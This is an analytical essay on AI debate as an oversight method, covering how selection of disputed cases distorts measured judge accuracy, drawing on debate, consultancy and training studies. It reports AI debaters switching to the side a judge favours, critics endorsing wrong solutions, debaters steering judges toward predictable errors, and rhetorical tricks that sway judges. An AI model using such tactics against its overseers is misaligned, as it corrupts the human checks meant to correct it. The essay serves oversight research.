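A debater that can choose its side may also consider who is judging. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this with moral dilemmas and contested opinions. They first recorded the views of four models and kept 145 questions that each model answered consistently when they repeated and reworded the question. They then told each model about a judge who would probably disagree with it and asked the model which side it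 wanted to defend. If a model put duty ahead of retribution, for example, they described a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice.

Carro and colleagues found that models often switched to the side the judge seemed to favour when given a description of the judge, but rarely departed from their earlier view without one. If both debaters switched this way, they would agree and the judge would hear only one side. This could not happen in the experiment because the second debater had to argue the opposite side and neither debater could concede.

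Switching may make a debater less persuasive, since all four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own view. A debater might therefore do better to defend what it believes before a mildly hostile judge, in which case some disputes would remain. The experiment can't show when switching is the better choice, because the AI model that judged the debates was told to be objective and did not play the character described to the debaters.

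That judge was also fairly predictable. In one format it gave 24 verdicts on each question, with different debaters arguing each side. On average, 84.5% of the verdicts on a question favoured the same answer. A debater with information about the judge's leanings could have predicted most verdicts before the debate began.

### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues provide the best available data on how often debaters agree when no rule forces them apart. Their debates have four steps:

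1. A proposer writes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle.
2. A critic, which is another copy of the same model, reads the solution and declares whether it agrees.
3. The two exchange speeches, but neither may change position.
4. A weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct, even if the critic agreed with it.

Under the instructions for the programming debates, both debaters win if the critic agrees with a correct solution, and both lose if the critic agrees with a wrong one.

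Elasky and colleagues compared these debates with consultancy and scored the judge using macro-F1. This measure gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who approves everything scores badly.

| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in judge's score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
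| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2, within chance |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4, within chance |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt, mainly because the judge did better in consultancy. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics problems in a later update, and debate helped two of three pairings on them. One commenter objected that a setup whose critic is free to agree is closer to a grading aid than to an adversarial debate.

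Because the judge rules on every solution, the published counts show what a developer would have missed by calling the judge only when the critic disagreed. These percentages follow from those counts:

| Debater | Solutions that were wrong | Solutions the critic agreed with | Share of those that were wrong | Share of all wrong solutions that the critic endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 26% | 77% | 9% | 27% |
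| Qwen3.5-35B | 35% | 68% | 19% | 37% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 32% | 82% | 21% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38% | 70% | 12% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40% | 79% | 26% | 51% |

Solutions were more likely to be right when the critic agreed with them, but sometimes not by much. Opus's solutions were wrong 40% of the time overall and 26% of the time when the critic agreed. A judge ruling only on disagreements would have skipped about 790 of every 1,000 Opus solutions, including about 202 wrong ones.

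In all five pairings, critics endorsed wrong solutions more often than they objected to correct ones. Opus critics endorsed a wrong solution in 20.2% of debates and objected to a correct one in 1.7%. Elasky and colleagues had an AI model review a sample of these endorsements. In at least 85% of the sample, the critic had accepted the proposer's mistaken interpretation of the problem and checked the solution against it. No human has checked the AI reviewer's labels.

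Some disputes came from misreading. In one puzzle, an Opus critic worked out the same correct row of numbers as the proposer, but read a 6 in the proposer's row as a 7 and objected. The proposer quoted the row again, and the critic repeated the objection. False objections were more common on programming problems, where a critic can make a mistake while tracing the code by hand and still sound plausible.

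Elasky and colleagues do not report the judge's accuracy separately for solutions that the critic accepted and solutions that it disputed. That comparison would show directly how a filter on disagreement changes measured accuracy. The closest figures, in the update, separate cases in which the critic was right from cases in which it was wrong. They give the judge's recall, the share of solutions of a given kind that the judge labels correctly, on programming problems:

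| Debater | Judge's recall when the critic was right | When the critic was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.90 | 0.56 |

Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges mostly accepted the critic's claims without scrutiny. They also warn against comparing the rows because of a selection effect. A better critic makes fewer mistakes, and those mistakes are probably on harder questions. In every pairing, the judge and critic came from the same model family, so they may have shared blind spots.

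Judges sometimes overruled debaters who had correctly agreed. In one programming debate, the proposer and critic both rightly said that the code worked, but the judge rejected it because of a bug that an earlier line had already ruled out. A developer who discarded questions on which the debaters agreed would miss such errors, as well as wrong solutions that everyone accepted.

Debaters can also disagree when both are wrong. In experiments reported in February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako had two debaters each write a program for the same task. When both programs were wrong, the judge reached the correct verdict only 11% of the time in debate, compared with 62% when the debaters argued separately. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections assumes one of them must be right. The team later attributed much of the problem to ambiguous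 instructions and faulty tests in the benchmark, so the 11% may be weak evidence about debate itself.

### When both debaters can predict the judge's mistake

The court in the Priest-Klein model makes no mistakes, but real judges do, and debaters may learn to predict those mistakes. No known study works out which disputes reach the judge in that case, so the following calculation is derived from the model, not from experiments.

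Suppose the speed limit is 30 mph, but the judge believes it is 40. The judge will wrongly clear any driver whose speed was between the two. Two debaters know about the judge's mistake and estimate the driver's speed with independent errors of 3 mph. Each may take either side, a draw earns half the reward, and they care only about the verdict. If we measure speed from the true limit in units of 10 mph, the true standard is 0, the judge's standard is 1 and the debaters' error σ is 0.3.

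Consider a driver who was going 35 mph, so that y = 0.5. The true answer is that she was speeding. A debater who estimates her speed correctly will put the chance of winning with that answer at:

Φ((0.5 − 1)/0.3) = Φ(−1.67) ≈ 5%

Here Φ is the area under the normal curve to the left of a given point. The false answer looks much safer. A debater will choose the true one only if it overestimates her speed by more than 5 mph, which also happens about 5% of the time. The table gives the results for 1,000 drivers at each speed:

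| True speed | Both give the true answer | Debaters disagree | Both give the false answer | Verdict when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 35 mph | 2 | 91 | 907 | Wrong |
| 39 mph | 136 | 466 | 398 | Wrong |
| 41 mph | 398 | 466 | 136 | Right |
| 45 mph | 907 | 91 | 2 | Right |

The disputes cluster around 40 mph, where the judge's verdict is hard to predict, rather than around the true limit. At 35 mph the judge would be wrong every time, but in nine out of ten cases nobody asks for a verdict. If the debaters were copies that made identical errors, they would never disagree, and at 35 mph both would give the false answer in about 952 of 1,000 cases.

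The result depends on the assumptions that the debaters know the judge's standard, lose nothing by agreeing and have no preference for the truth. Carro and colleagues observed models switching to the side a judge seemed to favour, which makes the last assumption more plausible.

Having the judge rule on agreed answers would not help, because the judge would approve the false one. Elasky and colleagues have suggested a training reward that is zero when the debaters agree, but negative for both if their shared answer is wrong. If the judge decides which answers are wrong, this reward penalises debaters who agree on the truth but not those who agree that the driver was within the limit.

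### Debaters that look for human errors

Irving (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He warns that trained debaters might bring people exactly the questions people get wrong.

A developer might argue that debate is safe because people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, ε. That share depends on which questions are counted. People may be right on 99% of the questions they normally meet, which makes ε 1%. But after training, the debaters determine which questions people see. If most of those came from the 1% that people get wrong, people would be wrong most of the time. Irving presents this as a possibility and reports no case of it.

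*Debate with self play best of n optimization*, by the research group Arcadia Alignment, shows that selecting solutions by a judge's ratings can favour those the judge wrongly rates highly. The proposer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote 50 solutions to each problem, and the researchers favoured the ones that a weaker judge rated most highly. On ten programming problems, stronger selection raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. When a critic attacked each solution before the judge rated it, the win rate fell and accuracy rose. Also selecting the strongest critiques made no measurable difference.

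Irving's debaters and the two in the speeding example have the same aim, which is to be on the side that the judge will favour. Whether they avoid the judge's mistake or head straight for it depends on the rules. The incentives suggest the following outcomes, which no experiment has compared:

| Rule | What debaters do when they can predict a mistake | Does the mistake reach the judge? |
|---|---|---|
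| Free choice of answer, with a draw for agreement | Both give the answer the judge favours | Rarely |
| Assigned sides | The side that the mistake favours builds its case on it | Yes, and the judge rules wrongly |
| A tie goes to whoever answered first | The first debater gives the answer the judge favours, and the second has to oppose it | Yes, and the judge rules wrongly |
| Debaters choose which subclaim the judge decides | Each looks for a subclaim on which the judge errs in its favour | Yes, more often than by chance |
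| Chance chooses the subclaim | They can influence only how the argument is divided | Sometimes |
| The judge rules on agreed answers too | Both give the answer the judge favours | Yes, and the judge approves it |

Irving describes debate as a faster way to evaluate a large computation that uses human judgments along the way. If those judgments are systematically biased, the full computation may give unsafe results even if a judge examines every step.

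Irving's proposed remedy gives one debater a limited power to overrule people. In the UK AISI post, Alice argues for a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob marks questions making up no more than ε of the total, and if the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the human answer with any other. Alice can therefore win only with an argument that would survive that many human errors, wherever they fell. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can mark ten. He can defeat an argument that depends on a single question, but not one that needs a majority of 25 questions if people would answer all 25 in Alice's favour, because she would keep 15 and needs only 13.

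In a real debate, the set would be far too large for Bob to write out. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, nicknamed Cliff, at the start and asking it about each question as it comes up. Cliff starts afresh every time, so earlier questions can't affect its answers. The developer also tests Cliff on randomly drawn questions to check that it doesn't reject more than a fraction ε of them.

The developer still has to decide which collection of questions to draw from. The questions that trained debaters raise are easy to record, but nobody may know what the natural mix looks like. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many questions have no known answers. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes supply better answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers might raise ε until debate stops making progress on useful tasks, then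 lower it a little. Wei Dai also worried that the rule might be too strict. If the human answers relevant to a dispute cover only a tiny fraction of all possible questions, Bob could reject every one of them, and Alice could not win even when she was right.

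## What judged disputes reveal about judge accuracy

If a developer later learns the right answers to the disputed questions, they can calculate the judge's accuracy on those questions. The judge's accuracy on all questions also depends on how it would have ruled on the questions the debaters agreed on, which it never judged.

### One equation with an unknown

Let d be the share of questions that are disputed, Ad the judge's accuracy on those questions, and Au the accuracy it would have on the agreed ones. Its accuracy on all questions, A, is then:

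A = d × Ad + (1 − d) × Au

The developer knows what share of questions are disputed and how often the judge is right on them, but not how often the judge would be right on the questions where the debaters agree. If 10% of questions are disputed and the judge is right on 65% of those, the judge's accuracy across all questions could be anywhere from 6.5% to 96.5%. The questions debaters agree on are probably easier on average, which would make the judge more accurate on them than on disputed ones. But this can fail to hold when both debaters foresee that the judge would make a mistake and agree on the false answer.

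In a hypothetical set of 10,000 questions, the debaters agree on 9,000 and are wrong on 300 of those. They disagree on the other 1,000, where one of the two answers is always right and the judge picks it 65% of the time. If asked about the 9,000 agreed answers, the judge would accept 95% of the right ones and reject 10% of the wrong ones. The system uses the agreed answer when there is one and the judge's choice otherwise.

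| Questions | Number | Judge is right, or would be | System gives the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 1,000 | 650 | 650 |
| Agreed, and the answer is right | 8,700 | 8,265 | 8,700 |
| Agreed, and the answer is wrong | 300 | 30 | 0 |
| All | 10,000 | 8,945 (89.5%) | 9,350 (93.5%) |

The judge's accuracy is 65% on disputed questions and 89.5% on all questions, while the system's accuracy is 93.5%. Having this judge review every answer would lower the system's accuracy, because the judge would reject 435 correct undisputed answers and catch only 30 wrong ones.

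The system makes 650 errors. The judge causes 350 of them by choosing the wrong side of a dispute. The other 300 never reach the judge, so even a perfect judge could raise the system's accuracy only to 97%.

Now suppose the debaters agree on a wrong answer 900 times instead of 300, perhaps because a new version of the model has a blind spot that both copies share. The system's accuracy falls to 87.5%. But there are still 1,000 disputes and the judge still gets 65% of them right, so the developer sees no change.

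### High accuracy from a judge who barely checks

In this example the judge would be right on 92% of agreed questions, compared with 65%, but mostly because the debaters are usually right when they agree. A judge who accepted every agreed answer without reading it would be right on 96.7%.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, use a similar case to argue that judge accuracy is the wrong way to evaluate methods like debate. They imagine a scheme called OpenTrust, in which an AI chooses its own answer and the judge always believes it. Current models are mostly truthful, so this judge would score very well while providing no oversight. In a small test on school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time.

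An alternative measure, the agent score difference, compares how strongly the judge believes an AI arguing for the truth with how strongly it believes one arguing for a falsehood. If the judge gives the truthful AI's answer a probability of 0.8 and the lying AI's answer 0.6, the difference is ln(0.8) − ln(0.6), or about 0.29. A judge that believes everything it is told scores zero.

Another measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a judge who is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The next table applies both measures to the example, using the judge's acceptance rates as its probabilities and assuming that each side is right in half of the disputes:

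| | Disputed questions | Agreed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy | 65% | 92% |
| Chance of accepting a right answer | 65% | 95% |
| Chance of accepting a wrong answer | 35% | 90% |
| Agent score difference | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| MCC | 0.30 | 0.04 |

By either measure, the judge is far better at telling right from wrong on the disputed questions, where its accuracy is lower.

Kenton and colleagues track the judge's MCC separately from the trained model's accuracy on new problems, and a judge with a lower MCC can still produce a model that is nearly as accurate. They repeated their mathematics training with a weaker judge and let the solver reply to the critic. This judge's MCC started lower than that of the standard judge, which saw no reply, and fell at a similar rate. The trained model still came close to the accuracy reached with the standard judge.

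The acceptance rates of 95% and 90% are invented. To estimate real rates, a developer would need to know how judges treat an answer that nobody opposes, and consultancy experiments give a rough idea. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after either a debate or a consultancy. The published counts show that after a consultancy, judges accepted the consultant's position in 84% of sessions when it was true and rejected it in 37% when it was false. With those rates in the example above, the judge's accuracy on all questions would be about 81% instead of 89.5%.

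Judges who held a false belief switched to the right answer in only 19% of sessions when the consultant supported that belief, compared with 75% when the consultant argued against it. In AI debate, a judge who shared the debaters' mistake would be like the judges whose consultant supported their false belief. Such a judge might correct the mistake even less often, because the consultants in the study were instructed to argue for false claims, and a mistake that two capable models both make without instruction may be harder to spot.

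### A falling score with an unchanged judge

Measured accuracy can also mislead a developer who only wants to know whether the judge is improving. Suppose the judge is right on 95% of easy disputes and 60% of hard ones. Early in training, half of the disputes are easy. Later, after the debaters have learned not to contest easy questions, only a fifth of the disputes are easy.

| | Share of disputes that are easy | Accuracy on easy disputes | Accuracy on hard disputes | Measured accuracy |
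|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 50% | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Later, same judge | 20% | 95% | 60% | 67% |
| Later, worse judge | 61% | 95% | 50% | 77.5% |

In the second row, the score has dropped by more than ten points because the debaters are better, although the judge is exactly as good as before. In the third row, the judge has become no better than chance on hard disputes, but the score doesn't show this because a larger share of the disputes are easy.

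The same thing happens in lawsuits, where the easy cases end early.

The problem also affects comparisons between two judges or two sets of debate rules. If one set of rules leads debaters to settle more of the easy questions themselves, its judge will face harder disputes and may look worse. To compare judges fairly, a developer has to give them the same questions.

### The short-story experiments of 2023 and 2024

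Early experiments avoided this problem by fixing the questions in advance and assigning the sides. Three of the best known used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, people debated and judged, and the judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The researchers chose the questions in three steps:

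1. They started from a part of QuALITY called HARD. Most readers who had only 45 seconds with the story got these questions wrong, while every reader with unlimited time got them right.
2. They kept the questions that needed more than a sentence or two of context, so that a debater couldn't win with a single quotation.
3. They set the right answer against the wrong answer that careful readers most often named as the best distractor.

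The stories were fiction, so judges had little basis for choosing an answer before the debate. In 91% of debates, they initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Their 84% accuracy is therefore good evidence that the debate informed them.

The first step removes easy questions, as a filter on disagreement would. But it also removes every question on which careful readers disagree, which a filter on disagreement would keep. Two capable debaters who both had the story and could choose their answers would probably agree on nearly all the HARD questions. The 84% is the judges' accuracy when a debater has to argue against an answer that careful readers accept. It may not apply to disputes that arise because the evidence is unclear.

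*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment with AI debaters. The experiment used only the HARD questions whose answers all the careful readers had also called unambiguous.

| Method | Accuracy of human judges | Accuracy of AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

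An AI judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed much of the gap to that accuracy. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 human judges and kept 21, based on how well the recruits agreed with one another and explained their decisions. The 88% is therefore the accuracy of consistent and articulate judges.

Khan and colleagues measured win rate and judge accuracy separately. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters argued every question twice, swapping sides, and the win rate was the average across both debates. Calculating it doesn't require an answer key. They then used the known answers to measure judge accuracy in debates between copies of one model. Judges were more accurate when the debating model had a higher win rate, which suggests that a developer without an answer key could use win rate as a guide to judge accuracy.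 But they found this link on questions with a clear right answer, in debates where an opponent was assigned to argue the other side. In consultancy, more persuasive consultants led to less accurate judges.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model to win debates on HARD questions, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Both sides had to argue every question before and after training, so a change in the mix of disputes can't explain the gain.

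An untrained GPT-4 Turbo judge sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, so Arnesen and colleagues trained it on earlier human verdicts to expect each side to be right half the time. That expectation is correct when experimenters assign the sides evenly, but not when debaters choose their own answers and one of them is usually right. In that case, a judge with this training may give too little weight to the better debater.

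### Human judges with false beliefs and biases

More recent studies examine how debate works on people who begin with mistaken beliefs or are easily swayed. These studies select the judges or the arguments as well as the questions.

Carro and colleagues had 507 human participants across their formats. About half of the judges started with a false belief, so that the study could measure both how often debate corrects people and how often it misleads them. The overall accuracy therefore depends on the share of judges who started with a false belief.

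Their AI results show by how much. They told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief and measured its accuracy on specific claims before and after a debate. The last row of the table is a recalculation for a different mix:

| Judges | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Told to hold the true belief | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Told to hold the false belief | 13.1% | 8.1% |
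| Half of each, as in the experiment | 52.3% | 50.8% |
| Nine in ten with the true belief | 83.6% | 84.9% |

Debate seems to reduce accuracy slightly with the experiment's mix and raise it with the other. The judge behaves identically in both rows, so the difference comes only from the change in population. Neither figure is evidence about debate, because the overall change in the experiment was well within what chance could produce.

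Carro and colleagues also tried keeping only the verdicts that human judges felt confident about. Accuracy was 61.3% for all verdicts and 75.0% for those with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of verdicts met that threshold, which implies that judges were right on about 56% of the rest. Low confidence is therefore a useful warning sign, but a developer who reported only the 75% would be making another selection error.

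*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks sway human judges. In each debate, one AI accused the true culprit in a detective story and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, by making them longer, adding jargon or logical fallacies, or repeating an early claim as an anchor. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

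The tricks moved verdicts toward the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

Average accuracy could completely hide a judge's susceptibility to tricks. Suppose a judge is right 60% of the time without tricks, and using them raises a side's chance of winning by 8.6 points. The judge would be right about 69% of the time when the truthful side used tricks and about 51% when the lying side did. If both sides used them equally often, the average would still be 60%.

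Liu and colleagues filtered their material in two ways that affect how far the result generalises. As the innocent suspect, they chose the person readers of the story had most often suspected, which makes the disputes closer than a random pairing would. They also tested each rewritten debate on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore come from tricks that had already worked on at least one AI model, and randomly chosen tricks would probably have a smaller effect. Debaters trained to win would make a similar selection, though the study didn't test whether they learn to.

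Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this gap as an effect of speaking order. But the study used only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. The gap could also arise if the two stories in which it spoke first were easier.

### When the sample contains only disagreements

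Jiang and colleagues studied 620 cases in which two models disagreed and one was right. Of the samples in the studies here, theirs is closest to what a real filter that selects for disagreement would produce.

They compared standard debate with a method they call disagreement resolution. Two AI consultants, as they call the experts, look for the point on which their disagreement turns. After reading each other's arguments, each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model then gives the final answer. There are three possible endings:

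- Truth consensus: both now give the right answer.
- Agreement trap: both now give the wrong answer.
- Disagreement collapse: they still disagree.

Let T be the share of cases that end in truth consensus and U the share that end in disagreement. Let q be the chance that the judge picks the right answer when the two still disagree. If the judge always accepts a consensus, then:

Judge accuracy ≈ T + U × q

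Agreement traps add nothing to accuracy, because the judge approves the wrong answer. In standard debate neither side can change its answer, so T is 0, U is 1 and accuracy is q. The full formula allows for a judge who occasionally rejects a consensus or picks an answer neither consultant proposed.

On average, judges were right in 62.1% of cases with disagreement resolution and 49.2% with debate. Disagreement resolution did better in 10 of 12 combinations of exam, judge and pair of models. The average gain was 21.3 percentage points for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking but 4.3 for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

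The judge contributed very little to the 62.1%. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the consultants reached agreement in 607 of 619 completed cases, and the judge accepted their answer in 605 of those. The published accuracies imply that at least 215 cases, roughly a third of the sample, ended in an agreement trap, in which a model that started with the right answer was talked out of it. On the hardest exam, this happened to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 in more than half the cases.

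If a developer called the judge only for disputes that survived the discussion, the judge would decide 12 of 619 cases. Its accuracy on those 12 would barely affect the system's accuracy.

The stronger model of each pair was right in 64.6% of cases on average, so always trusting it would have beaten both methods. However, a judge would need to know which model was stronger.

Jiang and colleagues checked whether their result arose because one model was right more often than the other. They dropped cases until each model was right about half the time, and disagreement resolution still did better in 11 of 12 comparisons.

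The experiment suggests that when two cooperative models disagree and one of them is right, but the judge is weak, it is better on average to let the models change their minds than to make them argue fixed positions, as in debate. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the consultants try to be accurate, and say that both methods are vulnerable if a model is dishonest.

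The filter leaves out questions that both models get right and questions that both get wrong, but both kinds matter for a whole system. Suppose that on a 100-question exam, both models are right on 50 questions, neither is right on 20, and exactly one is right on 30. If the average results applied, the system would answer 64.8% of the exam correctly with debate and 68.6% with disagreement resolution. Disagreement resolution's 12.9-point advantage would shrink to 3.9 points, and neither method would get any of the 20 questions right on which both models are wrong.

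The studies differ so much in what they count that their accuracy figures can't be ranked against one another:

| Study | Which cases it keeps | Judge accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | Story questions that careful readers all get right and hurried readers mostly get wrong | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Similar questions whose answer careful readers also call unambiguous | 88% (human), 76% (AI) |
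| Rahman and colleagues | 121 COVID-19 claims, filtered by an AI model and by hand; 68 judges chosen from 650 for their beliefs | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Little-known technologies; about half of the judges start with a false belief | 57.6% (human) |
| Liu and colleagues | Four detective stories with a plausible rival suspect; most debates contain a trick that worked on an AI judge | 63% or 41%, depending on who speaks first |
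| Jiang and colleagues | Exam questions on which two models disagree and one is right | 49.2% (AI) |

Only the last study selected questions because the debaters disagreed. It also has the lowest overall figure, but it used much weaker judges and harder questions than the story experiments, so the low figure can't be due to the filter alone.

### A judge who expects only hard cases

So far we have assumed that the judge is equally careful whatever cases arrive. In *The Judging Game*, Katz and Sandroni (2022) ask what a rational judge would do after noticing that easy cases tend to settle.

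In the model, every case is either easy or hard. In an easy case the arguments clearly favour one side, and a judge who studies them always rules correctly. In a hard case the arguments are evenly balanced, so studying them doesn't change the judge's belief. The litigants know which kind of case they have. They go to trial when they disagree about the judge, for instance because one side thinks the judge leans its way and the other thinks the judge is neutral.

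If the judge studies every case, both sides of an easy case can foresee the verdict, so they settle. Only hard cases reach the court. The judge then gains nothing from studying them and might as well rule from prior belief, or toss a coin if that belief favors neither side. But once litigants learn that the judge has stopped studying, some of them take easy cases to court, since even a bad argument might win. The judge then makes avoidable mistakes, which gives the judge a reason to start studying again. Katz and Sandroni call this the paradox of open methods.

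The stable result is a mixture, in which the judge studies some cases and a few easy cases go to trial. Two formulas describe it when few judges have a leaning:

- The judge studies a case with probability 1 − 4c/u, where c is each side's cost of going to trial and u is the amount at stake.
- The share of tried cases that are easy is k/(0.5 × D), where k is the judge's cost of studying a case and D is how much the judge dislikes making an avoidable mistake.

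The second formula follows from how the judge decides whether to study. A judge who guesses in an easy case is wrong half the time, so studying is worth the effort only if enough cases are easy.

Suppose a trial costs each side 5% of the stake, and an avoidable mistake is 20 times as bad for the judge as the effort of studying a case. The judge then studies 80% of cases, and 10% of the cases in court are easy. The share of easy cases in court stays at 10% whether half of all disputes are easy or nearly all are.

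Now assume that hard cases do have a right answer and the judge finds it half the time. The judge's accuracy on tried cases is:

- Hard cases: 90% × 50% = 45%
- Easy cases the judge studies: 10% × 80% × 100% = 8%
- Easy cases the judge guesses: 10% × 20% × 50% = 1%

The judge's overall accuracy on the disputes that reach it is 54%, so someone who saw only those disputes would think the judge was barely better than chance. If 90% of all disputes were easy, the same judge would be 95% accurate on a random sample of them.

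When cases take less effort to study, litigants settle more of the easy ones, so a larger share of verdicts are arbitrary and fewer are avoidable mistakes. The judge doesn't study more cases as a result. Sandroni says "The more arbitrariness, the better the system is" in Kellogg Insight's *Is It a Coin Flip or Is It Justice?* (2025).

The model only partly fits AI debate. AI debaters usually pay nothing for a verdict, and under the first formula, the judge studies nearly every case as the cost of a trial approaches zero. An AI judge that reads whatever transcript it receives also has no obvious reason to save effort, although training on disputes could teach it to rely on a prior belief about which side tends to win.

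Human judges can have a reason to stop a debate early. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges lost 0.05 points for each extra round. The penalty was small, since a judge could offset it by moving from 50% to about 52% confidence in the right answer. Yet in a third of the mistaken verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind. Liu and colleagues dropped 31 of 400 participants for reading implausibly fast or failing a check on the story, so their figures describe attentive participants. Judges may be less careful when a developer buys thousands of verdicts on hard disputes.

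In Jiang and colleagues' sample, a judge who assumed the stronger model was right and always sided with it would look more accurate on disputes than one who read the debates, but would approve every mistake that model made.

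## How missing disputes change the training signal

Debate training uses the judge's verdicts as rewards, so a question that never reaches the judge has no direct effect on what the debaters learn. abramdemski raised this problem in the 2020 forum discussion about how to judge debates, and others suggested several remedies.

### The 2020 exchange over identical answers

abramdemski argued that two debaters who give the same answer provide no training signal, because neither does better than the other. That would matter little if debaters agreed only after they had found the right answer. But the two debaters are usually one neural network, so they may agree early in training and on wrong answers.

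Rohin Shah proposed discarding such rounds and resampling, and thought that if nearly all answers were the same, training was probably finished. Results from Elasky and colleagues' debates support abramdemski, who disagreed with Shah about what agreement shows. The critics in those debates endorsed between 22% and 53% of the wrong solutions they read.

If resampling means moving to a new question, the debaters still learn nothing from the one they agreed on. Resampling the same question can take many attempts. If a model gives its most common answer 99% of the time, two copies differ in only about 2% of attempts, so it takes about 50 attempts to get one dispute. abramdemski added that these rare disputes might discourage the model from varying its answers. Most alternatives to the usual answer are worse, the right answer may hardly ever come up, and a half-trained debater may be unable to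 defend it.

Shah next suggested importance sampling, in which rare answers are drawn more often than the model would produce them and then given less weight. If the developer makes the 1% answer appear half the time, each appearance gets 0.01/0.5, or one fiftieth, of the normal weight. Training becomes less erratic because the developer gets many small updates instead of a few large ones, but the average effect of the rare answer stays as small as before.

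Shah also suggested giving the model an extra reward for varied answers, called an entropy bonus, and gradually removing it. If the bonus moved the model from a 99–1 split between two answers to an 80–20 split, two copies would disagree 32% of the time instead of 2%. abramdemski agreed that some version of this would probably work. The bonus deals with early agreement, but it rewards variety whether or not the answers are true. Once the bonus is removed, the debaters will settle on whatever the judge favoured while it was in place.

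Vanessa Kosoy saw less of a problem. If rewards run from −1 to +1, a tie gives a reward of 0, and a learning algorithm should keep searching for a higher one. Kosoy conceded that debaters who agree have no incentive to find holes in each other's answer, so the debate may provide less feedback.

As abramdemski described it, Scott Garrabrant proposed having the debaters argue about unrelated claims. Each claim gets a defender and a critic. The defender of claim A and the critic of claim B form one team, the other two form the opposing team, and the judge decides which team did better. The claims almost never coincide, and nobody has to decide whether two answers are the same. Shah pointed out that answers to the same question are easier to compare. Kosoy worried that a judge might get used to good answers and stop scrutinising them, and thought that unrelated questions would not prevent this.

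### Questions that teach nothing in current training

Many current methods for training reasoning models have the same problem. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a model answers a question several times, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

Advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If every answer gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

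*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports training a small model on only 190 mathematics problems, each of which the model had either always solved or always failed in 512 attempts. The reward signal vanished, leaving mostly the effect of a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

Kosoy's rule for ties works in this setting as long as some attempts differ. Suppose Bob answers X and the model tries eight answers as Alice. Seven are X and earn 0, and the eighth is Y and earns +1 if the judge prefers it, so training moves the model toward Y. If all eight are X, they all earn 0 and training has no difference in reward to learn from. A model that answers X 99% of the time will answer X on all eight attempts in 92% of cases.

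Shah's resampling has also become common practice. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, describes DAPO, a method that drops any group whose rewards are all equal. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a similar method that discards questions that are too easy or too hard and draws new ones until the batch is full. With this method, average scores on five mathematics tests rose by 4.2% for a smaller model and 4.5% for a larger one, and training needed fewer than half as many updates to beat the unfiltered version.

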